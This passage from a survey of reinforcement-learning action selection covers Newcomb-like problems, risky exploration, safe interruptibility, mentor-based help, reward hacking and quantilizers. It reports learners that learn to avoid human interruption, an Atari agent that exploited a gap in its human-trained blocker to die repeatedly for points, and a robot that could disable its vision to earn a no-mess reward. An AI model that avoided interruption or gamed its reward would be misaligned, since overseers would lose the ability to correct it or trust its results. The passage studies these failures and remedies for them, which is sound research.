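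Lowering the temperature slowly doesn't always make softmax converge. Bell and colleagues describe a Repellor Problem with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often. Near that policy, each action's expected reward is about 5.1 times its own probability plus the probability of the next action in a cycle. If one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, its reward rises and the learner favours it even more. They proved that softmax with a falling temperature almost surely never converges on this problem.

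They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own policy, when a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it. In the epsilon-greedy runs, the learner kept changing its favourite action, and the swings grew longer.

Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always goes to the city the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Under any policy, one city is certainly safe, but the man has at least an even chance of going to the other.

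### Repeating what has worked

Psychologists call the tendency to repeat actions that were followed by reward the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argued that a chooser who applies it to a series of Newcomb-like problems will come to follow the evidential theory. The average reward that followed an action estimates the expected reward given that action, which is what the evidential theory maximizes. If a predictor of the draw is right 90% of the time, one-boxing averages 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, so the chooser one-boxes. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, but thinks it is useful because this description of the evidential theory often surprises people.

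When the predictor knows only the policy, a chooser that records the reward from each action under a fixed policy finds two-boxing better, as in the long rounds above. If it instead records the reward from each whole policy, it finds one-boxing better, because always one-boxing earns 1,000,000 per turn and always two-boxing earns 1,000. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems assigned values to policies, or to whatever else the learner chose directly, and found that the learner converged to the option with the highest evidential value.

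Causal theorists can accept all these figures. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) notes that they agree that someone who has taken both boxes will probably get only $1,000. They object to using such averages as a guide to action. The one-boxing average comes mostly from turns when the opaque box was full, and the two-boxing average from turns when it was empty. Similarly, a drug that doctors give mainly to mild cases will have a good recovery rate even if it does nothing. Causal theorists say that on any single turn, two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more than one-boxing.

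Past rewards cannot settle the dispute, because the chooser never sees what reward the other action would have brought on the same turn. The disagreement is smaller if the predictor bases its predictions on the chooser's past behaviour. One-boxing now then causes full boxes later, so the causal theory can recommend one-boxing on every turn but the last.

How the learner is rewarded also affects what it chooses. Oesterheld analysed an agent that tries to maximize the score it gets from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won and scores it on that, the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. If the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the winnings, the overseer's decision theory determines the choice instead. An overseer who reasons causally will always score two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an agent that follows evidential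 decision theory will take both boxes. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory existing learning algorithms follow.

### When exploration changes the evidence

In the first version of the repeated problem, accidental one-boxing earned 50,000 on average, while a learner that always one-boxed would get 1,000,000. More random trials would only make the estimate of 50,000 more precise. The essay *Predictable Exploration* attributes this difficulty to random exploration itself, which shows only what happens when the chooser takes an action unpredictably.

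Bell and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a self-driving car by letting it pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style probably comes out ahead because it prevents accidents. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they cut in front of the cars and refuse to give way, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

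An environment can also respond to the randomizing itself. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it expects the chooser to randomize. For an epsilon-greedy learner, one-boxing then pays nothing and two-boxing pays 1,000, however many trials it makes. At ε = 0.1, the learner settles on two-boxing and averages 950. It would have to stop exploring and commit to one-boxing to discover that the opaque box can contain a million.

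One remedy is to explore on a schedule that others can foresee. *Predictable Exploration* raises two problems with this. First, a learner that can also foresee its own schedule knows which action it will take next, and its estimates for the other actions may become unreliable. Second, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. A player who announces a round of cooperation therefore invites the other to defect, and so learns to defect as well.

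The essay therefore suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than one expects the other player to. A partner who can see this policy has a reason to cooperate, and the learner finds out that the policy works. A shrewder partner might keep defecting anyway, waiting for the learner to try a more generous policy.

Trying whole policies works well in Newcomb's problem, where a learner could announce 100 turns of one-boxing, then 100 of two-boxing, and compare the totals. But the number of trials needed grows quickly with the size of the task. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million policies, not counting those that randomize. Bell and colleagues mention that the learner could instead train a function to predict expected reward from a description of the policy, but they don't yet know how practical this is.

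### Infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built agents that evaluate policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong in some respects. When an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it judges each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy. Suppose it knows only that one arm gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time, that another does so between 40% and 80% of the time, and that the odds may change every turn. It takes the second arm, and keeps taking it even if the first repeatedly gives more reward.

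In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or 0. The predictor reads the agent's policy with 50% to 100% accuracy. At 90%, always one-boxing earns 9 on average and always two-boxing earns 2. One-boxing is the better policy at any accuracy above 55%, and in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

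These successes provide little evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The worst-case rule also has no effect, because nothing is left uncertain. Any agent that calculated the average reward of each policy from the same information would make the same choices. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* covers agents that meet such problems repeatedly, but its contribution is theoretical. It gives a condition under which the best policy in its model is also best in the original problem.

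In a separate test without a predictor, the agent did have something to learn. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally caused a catastrophic loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered one in 4% of runs. An ordinary Bayesian agent that initially gave risky worlds a probability of 1% suffered one in 65% of runs, while another that started with the correct 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 choices of the worse arm, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability.

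So far the method handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.

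## Harm done by trying actions

Random exploration takes no account of how much damage an action can do. Suppose a chooser has ten actions, one of them fatal, and uses epsilon-greedy choice with ε at 0.1. As long as the fatal action doesn't have the highest estimate, the chooser takes it with probability ε/10, or 1%, at each step. Its chance of dying within 100 steps is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ε at 0.01, the risk reaches 63% after about 1,000 steps.

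The regret formula for bandit problems understates the loss from a fatal action. It counts only the gap between that action's expected reward and the best action's, as if the chooser could carry on as before, but the chooser also loses every reward that would have come later. The same happens after any other action that leads into a trap, a state from which the chooser can never return.

### What softmax can and can't prevent

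If all ten estimates start at zero, softmax takes the fatal action with probability 10% on the first step, whatever the temperature. If the chooser survives long enough to learn that the other nine actions give 0.5 each, that probability falls to 0.9% per step at a temperature of 0.2, about the same as under epsilon-greedy, and to 0.07% at a temperature of 0.1.

The chooser still has no evidence that the fatal action is dangerous. That action ranks last only because its starting estimate was lower than the rewards from the others. An excellent untried action would have the same estimate, so softmax would choose it just as rarely.

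Softmax is much better at preventing repeated harm. Suppose the dangerous action causes an injury with a reward of −1, and the chooser survives. After one injury, softmax at a temperature of 0.2 takes that action about once in 16,000 steps, while epsilon-greedy still takes it once in 100. Over the next 10,000 steps, softmax leads to an average of 0.6 further injuries and epsilon-greedy to 100.

Strongly favoring actions with high past reward can increase the danger if an action is usually good but occasionally fatal. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 but kills the chooser one time in 1,000, while the other nine safely give 0.5. The risky action has the highest estimated reward until it kills. A greedy chooser that has found it has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 steps, compared with about 14% for softmax at a temperature of 0.2 and just under 10% for uniform choice.

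### Full exploration against survival

Reducing ε over time lowers the risk from the action that is always fatal, but it can also prevent the learner from finding good actions. Let p(t) be the probability that a surviving learner takes the fatal action on step t. The chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − p(t) over all steps, which is above zero exactly when the sum of the p(t) is finite and none of them equals 1.

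Under epsilon-greedy, any other action that doesn't look best has the same probability p(t) of being chosen. The learner is certain to keep trying that action only if the same sum is infinite. For ten actions, the chances of survival are as follows.

| ε on step t | Survives 100 steps | Survives a million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/t | 59% | 24% | 0% |
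| 1/t² | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The schedule 1/t explores enough for the greedy-in-the-limit condition, but it makes death certain in the end. Under 1/t² the learner will probably survive. However, if the best action looks no more promising than the fatal one, the learner also has a chance of more than 80% of never trying it. (Death is certain under the slower schedules only because the fatal action is always available. A learner that soon moves out of reach of the danger may survive.)

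A better rule for choosing actions can't resolve this conflict without more information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which before it acts, and it can't go back afterwards.

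Most proofs of low regret avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, or that someone periodically resets it. Others compare the learner only with the best that is still possible from its current position, so a learner permanently stuck with low reward counts as performing perfectly, because no other action would earn it more.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

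Even the lenient standard of strong asymptotic optimality can require dangerous exploration. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its position, with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied such agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

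The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

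The title comes from applying this to the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead of happening, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

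The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting some situation but tries a particular sequence of actions there only n times.
2. Imagine an environment identical to the true one, except that one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never reaches the heaven in the imagined one.
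4. It therefore falls short of the best attainable reward there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every environment.

The agent must therefore keep repeating every such sequence forever. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is under 1%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best attainable reward only on average over time.

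The theorem doesn't cover ordinary epsilon-greedy, which explores too little to be asymptotically optimal in such a wide range of environments. With ε at 1/t, for example, the learner may miss a pattern that appears only once every 2ᵗ steps. The hazard arithmetic above still applies to epsilon-greedy, however. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent might survive for billions of steps. The word "incapacitated" can also overstate the harm. If people fence off every danger, the agent may become unable to reach its own destruction while it goes on doing its job.

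An agent that is willing to stop exploring also falls outside the theorem. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent starts with a 50% belief that this time will never come. Trying the uncertain action at the start is better than never trying it. But if a try on step 100 fails, the agent believes there is only about a 1% chance that the action will ever give a reward, and it isn't worth trying again. The agent may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable given their theorem.

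They also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor acts for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Mentee starts with a limited amount to learn, so its probability of deferring approaches zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

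Cohen and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof guarantees only that exploration is as safe as the mentor, so Mentee could still fall into a trap while pursuing reward.

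### Cliff walking

When harm isn't fatal, a learner can adapt to the risk from its own random choices. The standard example is cliff walking, which appears in course material from Drake University and in UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021). A walker crosses a grid by moving up, down, left or right, and each move gives a reward of −1. A cliff runs along the bottom between the start and the goal. Stepping off gives a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start. The shortest route follows the cliff's edge.

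With four moves and ε at 0.1, the walker accidentally steps off the edge with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5% per step. Over ten steps along the edge, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, about 22%, which lowers the expected reward by about 22. Taking a route one row higher lowers the reward by only 2. If the walker on that route moves back up after a slip, it falls only when it makes two random downward moves in a row, which reduces the chance of falling to about 0.6%.

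Because SARSA is an on-policy method, it accounts for the occasional random step off the cliff and learns a safer route. Q-learning ignores these random steps when it values the edge, so it learns the route that would be best without exploration, and the walker keeps falling off while it explores. According to the Drake University material, this is why Q-learning collects less reward than SARSA during learning. If ε falls to zero slowly enough, SARSA eventually learns the edge route too.

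With softmax, once the walker's estimates reflect the fall, the estimated value of stepping off the edge is about 100 lower than that of walking on, so at a temperature of 1 the walker practically never steps off. It still takes harmless detours fairly often, since they reduce its total reward by only about 2. But under any of these methods, the walker has to fall before it learns that the cliff is there.

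### Learning from interruptions

People sometimes prevent harm by interrupting a learner, but it may then learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

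Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the learner's actions. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still comes to prefer the actions that would be best without further interruptions.

A simple task shows the difference between the learners. In one state, the learner can take a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or take a reward of 1 and move to a second state. There it can collect another 1, unless an operator forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving to the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75.

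SARSA learns values that include the effect of interruptions, so it stays put to avoid them. Q-learning updates its estimates using only the best available action, so it still prefers the route worth 2. Ignoring the actions that actually follow made Q-learning worse at the cliff, but here it is an advantage. SARSA can gain the same advantage with a small change: after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

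The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action, so the operator can't always succeed in interrupting it from the start. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability that an interruption takes effect rise towards 1 as 1 − c′/√n(s), while ε falls as c/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and c and c′ are constants. The probability that the learner explores and isn't interrupted is then of order 1/n(s), which is just high enough for it to keep trying every action.

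This requires more exploration than the usual schedule. With c = 1, ε is still 1% after 10,000 visits to a state, compared with 0.01% under 1/n(s). The proof also applies only if the learner can reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover traps.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents learning at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for it in an environment where an agent can either cross a tile with a 50% chance of interruption or first step on a button that disables the interruption. It classes both SARSA and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible without modification.

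### Dangerous actions after training

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found that even a large penalty didn't stop a learner from repeating harmful actions in three Atari games. In Pong, for example, they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty higher than the most reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero.

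To find out why, they blocked a trained Pong agent's catastrophic actions and counted how often it attempted one. They compared its normal random choices with always taking the most probable action, and also tried switching off further learning. The table gives the number of attempts per episode.

| | Learning continues | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

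Removing the randomness didn't help while learning continued. The attempts fell only when learning stopped, which strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting. After it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept changing, from one in a billion to as much as 0.3, so it had to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn how bad the result was. The earlier estimate of one injury in 16,000 steps under softmax assumed that a bad result would stay in the chooser's table, but a neural network can lose that information when it learns about something else.

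### Rules and human blockers

Remedies for dangerous exploration differ in what someone has to know or provide in advance.

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Penalties | A way to recognize harm after it happens |
| Rule filter | Rules that identify dangerous actions before the learner takes them |
| Human blocking | A person who can spot danger in time and watch until there are enough examples |
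| Asking for help | A safe mentor and a way to recognize unfamiliar situations |

A learner can also rely on its initial beliefs. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent (2026) avoided most catastrophes in the test described earlier, but its designers had to give it hypotheses that included the danger.

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) adds a rule filter to epsilon-greedy. One version draws exploratory actions only from those that pass handwritten rules, such as not moving up when a car is close above. A stricter version also checks the greedy action and, if it breaks a rule, replaces it with a random action that passes. If no action passes, both versions draw from all the actions.

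In five games, both versions of the filter reduced deaths or collisions during training and achieved higher scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best score rose from 2,780 to 3,558 with the milder filter and 3,820 with the stricter one. Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which avoiding danger also improves the score, so a filter may reduce reward more elsewhere. The filters didn't eliminate deaths, because the rules covered only one step ahead and sometimes every available action was already dangerous. In one game, a rule that a classifier learned from examples worked almost as well as the handwritten ones, but learning such a rule requires examples of unsafe situations.

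An imperfect filter still reduces the risk of random accidents. If it stops the fatal action in the opening example 99% of the time, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of death reaches 63% only after 10,000 steps. This calculation fails if a gap in the filter leads to reward, because the learner will then learn to repeat the actions that exploit it.

Saunders and colleagues used human blocking to reduce the harm that agents do by trying actions. A person watched each game for about four and a half hours, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network trained to imitate these decisions then took over from the person. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents played well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

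An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than moving on to the second. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could get killed by waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner, where the blocker apparently didn't recognize the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level without blocking. Correcting mistakes in the training examples took 20 minutes and reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

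The main obstacle is the amount of human time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

time per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed for training.

In Pong, the person overseeing the agent needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues also used only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, whereas many real accidents result from a mistake made much earlier.

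### Asking for help

A learner takes up less of a mentor's time if it asks for help only when it needs to. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The aim is to keep the learner's total risk of catastrophe over the run close to the mentor's.

In general, if the share of steps on which a learner asks its mentor for help falls to zero as the run gets longer, the worst-case chance of catastrophe provably approaches 100%. This holds even if the mentor would avoid catastrophe with certainty.

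Suppose each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the learner faces a million situations and asks which action is safe in only about 1,000 sections, it has to guess in the remaining 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one throughout is only about 1 in 77,000.

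The learner can succeed if it knows a suitably simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues' method gives each candidate policy an exponential weight, much as EXP3 does for arms, and adjusts the weights according to the mentor's answers. The learner asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever its situation differs too much from every past one in which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take. If an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the learner's total additional risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero as the run gets longer.

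However, the rate of asking can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 10% of the steps when n is 1 and 72% when n is 10.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to tasks where the learner must also earn reward. In these tasks some mistakes are irreversible, nobody resets the learner, and the number of possible states may be infinite. Earlier methods with a mentor achieved low regret only when the number of states was finite. One of them, Kosoy's (2019), lets the learner take an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there, which is little use if no state occurs twice.

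With the new method, the average regret and the rate of asking the mentor for help both fall to zero. Regret is the shortfall from what the mentor would earn from the same starting state, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is mediocre. The bound on total regret grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each state. When n is 10, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

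## Harm done by favouring the highest measured reward

Most of the dangerous actions in the last section gave low rewards, so a chooser that survived could learn to avoid them. It can't learn to avoid a bad action if the measured reward for it is high. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the term "reward hacking" for a solution that maximizes the formal objective but defeats its purpose. In the paper's example, an office robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, and could earn the reward by disabling its own vision so that it doesn't find any. A chooser that picks at random would do this occasionally, while one that strongly favours high reward will keep doing it once it has discovered that the reward is high.

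### How selection finds errors

Random errors alone can mislead an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.54 on average. With 1,000 actions, it is too high by about 3.24. Using softmax to choose among the ten at a temperature of 1 reduces the average error of the chosen estimate to about 0.8, because softmax often picks an action that doesn't have the highest estimate. Auction theorists call this overestimation the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is usually one who overestimated the item's value.

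Choosing the highest estimate still helps if the actions' true values differ. If the true values and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates is on average about 2.18 above the mean, and half of that is a real difference while the rest is error. Further trials reveal this error, but they can't reveal a fault in the measurement itself, as when a robot gets a perfect score every time because it has disabled its vision.

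Rare but large measurement errors are the most dangerous. Suppose a program draws n candidate answers and submits the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. On average, one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that earns it a score above 1. Every other answer's score equals its true value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true value of the submitted answer is then 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

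| Candidates drawn | Chance of submitting a trick answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The average measured score rises all the way down the table. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where true reward peaks the hacking threshold. They proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They present this as the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows true reward to rise or fall throughout. In the example with normal errors, it keeps rising however many actions there are. A designer therefore needs some measurements of true reward to find out whether it peaks, and Khalaf and colleagues' method for locating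 the peak also requires them.

### Rare losses hidden by good outcomes

A chooser that scores actions by their best past outcome introduces its own measurement error, because that score can never fall. For example, a safe action might always give 0.9, while a risky one gives 1 in most cases but loses 100 once in every 100 tries on average, for an average of −0.01. Once the risky action has given 1, the chooser scores it above the safe one, however much it loses later.

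A chooser that relies on averages can also miss the danger at first, since there is a 61% chance of seeing no loss in 50 trials of the risky action. But if the first loss comes on the hundredth trial, the risky action's average drops from 1 to −0.01, and the chooser switches to the safe action. The risky action's best outcome is still 1, so softmax over best outcomes at a temperature of 0.05 chooses it 88% of the time, however many losses have occurred, and earns only about 0.10 per turn.

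Some search methods have the same fault in a less obvious form. The cross-entropy method draws a sample of candidate solutions, scores them, shifts its distribution towards the highest-scoring fraction and repeats. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that when scores are noisy, the method maximizes a quantile of the scores instead of their average. In the example above, the risky action beats the safe one in 99% of single trials, so it dominates the top tenth of the sample. Its losses all fall at the bottom of the sample, which the method discards.

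### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method of choosing actions that limits the damage from a wrong reward (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). The designer specifies a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by measured reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their base probabilities. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to always taking the highest-ranked action that has any base probability.

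Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and c(a) the harm it does that the measured reward leaves out, which is zero or more. The limit on expected harm follows in three steps:

1. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so drawing from them in proportion gives each a probability of D(a)/q. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets less.)
2. All other actions have a probability of zero, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base.
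3. Multiplying each probability by c(a) and adding up gives an expected harm of at most 1/q times the base's.

This proof doesn't use the measured reward, so the limit holds however wrong that reward is. Suppose human traders choose a plan in one of every 10,000 decisions that costs other people $1 million, for an expected harm of $100 per decision. A 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour causes an expected harm of at most $1,000 per decision. A maximizer causes $1 million of harm if that plan has the highest measured profit.

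Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, credits Taylor with a proof that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, all the hidden harm might come from that action. Among rules that stay within that limit, the quantilizer has the highest measured reward because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

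A smaller q raises both the measured reward and the possible harm. Suppose measured reward under the base is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and hidden harm averages 0.01. The quantilizer's average measured reward is then 1 − q/2 and its average harm is at most 0.01/q, so its true reward is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q. This lower bound is 0.49 for plain imitation (q = 1), peaks at 0.86 when q is about 0.14, and is slightly below zero at q = 0.01.

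### Softmax around a base distribution

Softmax can also start from a base distribution. Writing r(a) for the measured reward and τ for the temperature, the chooser takes action a with probability

π(a) = D(a) × exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = sum over all actions b of D(b) × exp(r(b)/τ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r(a)/τ) is at most exp(1/τ) and Z is at least 1. Softmax can therefore make an action at most exp(1/τ) times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and can increase expected harm by at most the same factor. This factor is about 7.4 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with the quantilizer's 10 at q = 0.1, and about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the limit for softmax, while halving q doubles the limit for the quantilizer.

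Expected harm comes close to the softmax limit when a rare harmful action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. If the base takes that action once in a million choices, softmax takes it 2.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at 0.05. If rewards are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, softmax at a temperature of 0.1 makes actions at most about ten times as likely as they are under the base. The average measured reward is then 0.90, compared with 0.95 for a 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same tenfold limit.

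Softmax has a different advantage. It is the policy that maximizes

average measured reward − τ × D(π‖base),

where D(π‖base) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced earlier, here measuring how far the policy π departs from the base. For any policy, this total equals τ ln Z minus τ times the policy's divergence from the softmax policy. It is therefore highest when that last divergence is zero, which happens only for softmax itself. As Khalaf and colleagues note, this is also the standard objective for training language models on human feedback.

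The quantilizer is therefore the best rule when the limit is on how much more likely any one action can become, and softmax is best when the limit is on average divergence. With evenly spread rewards, a softmax policy that diverges from the base as much as the 0.1-quantilizer does earns an average of 0.963, compared with the quantilizer's 0.95, but it makes the top-scoring actions about 27 times as likely as they are under the base. So a policy can diverge modestly on average and still make a rare harm much more likely.

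With a uniform base, the divergence penalty becomes the entropy bonus described earlier, apart from a constant. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) includes the standard result that lowering the temperature then never reduces the reward actually collected, provided the rewards and values are correct. The reason to keep the temperature up must therefore be errors in the rewards or values, or a need to explore.

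### What the limits depend on

A limit of ten times the base's harm is reassuring only if the base does very little harm. If the base draws uniformly from ten actions and one is fatal, as in the last section, a 0.1-quantilizer could choose the fatal action every time without exceeding the limit. Human behaviour is usually a much safer base, but a program trained to imitate people can make mistakes that people don't.

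The harm also depends on whether the harmful actions in the base distribution have the highest measured reward. Suppose 5% of human trades take a hidden risk, and these trades report the largest profits. A 0.1-quantilizer makes such trades half the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer makes only such trades. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

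The proof also covers only a single choice. If the chooser applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. With softmax at a temperature of 0.5, the factor can reach about 10¹⁷. The chooser can then routinely follow a plan that a person would almost never carry out in full, even though each step is fairly ordinary. Drawing a complete plan from the top tenth of human plans limits the factor to ten again, but the designer then needs a base distribution over complete plans.

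Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the base takes one action 1% of the time that does unmeasured harm of 100, and another 1% of the time that does unmeasured good of 100. Its hidden effects average zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer could take the harmful action 10% of the time and never take the helpful one. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but the possible loss is limited, either imitation or full maximization has a guarantee at least as good as that of any quantilizer in between.

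The largest drawback may be lost performance, since the same limit applies to good actions. If one human research plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.1-quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. To find one every time, a quantilizer would need q to be one in a million, and its expected harm could then be up to a million times the base's. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the better human attempts are good enough.

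### Tests of softer selection

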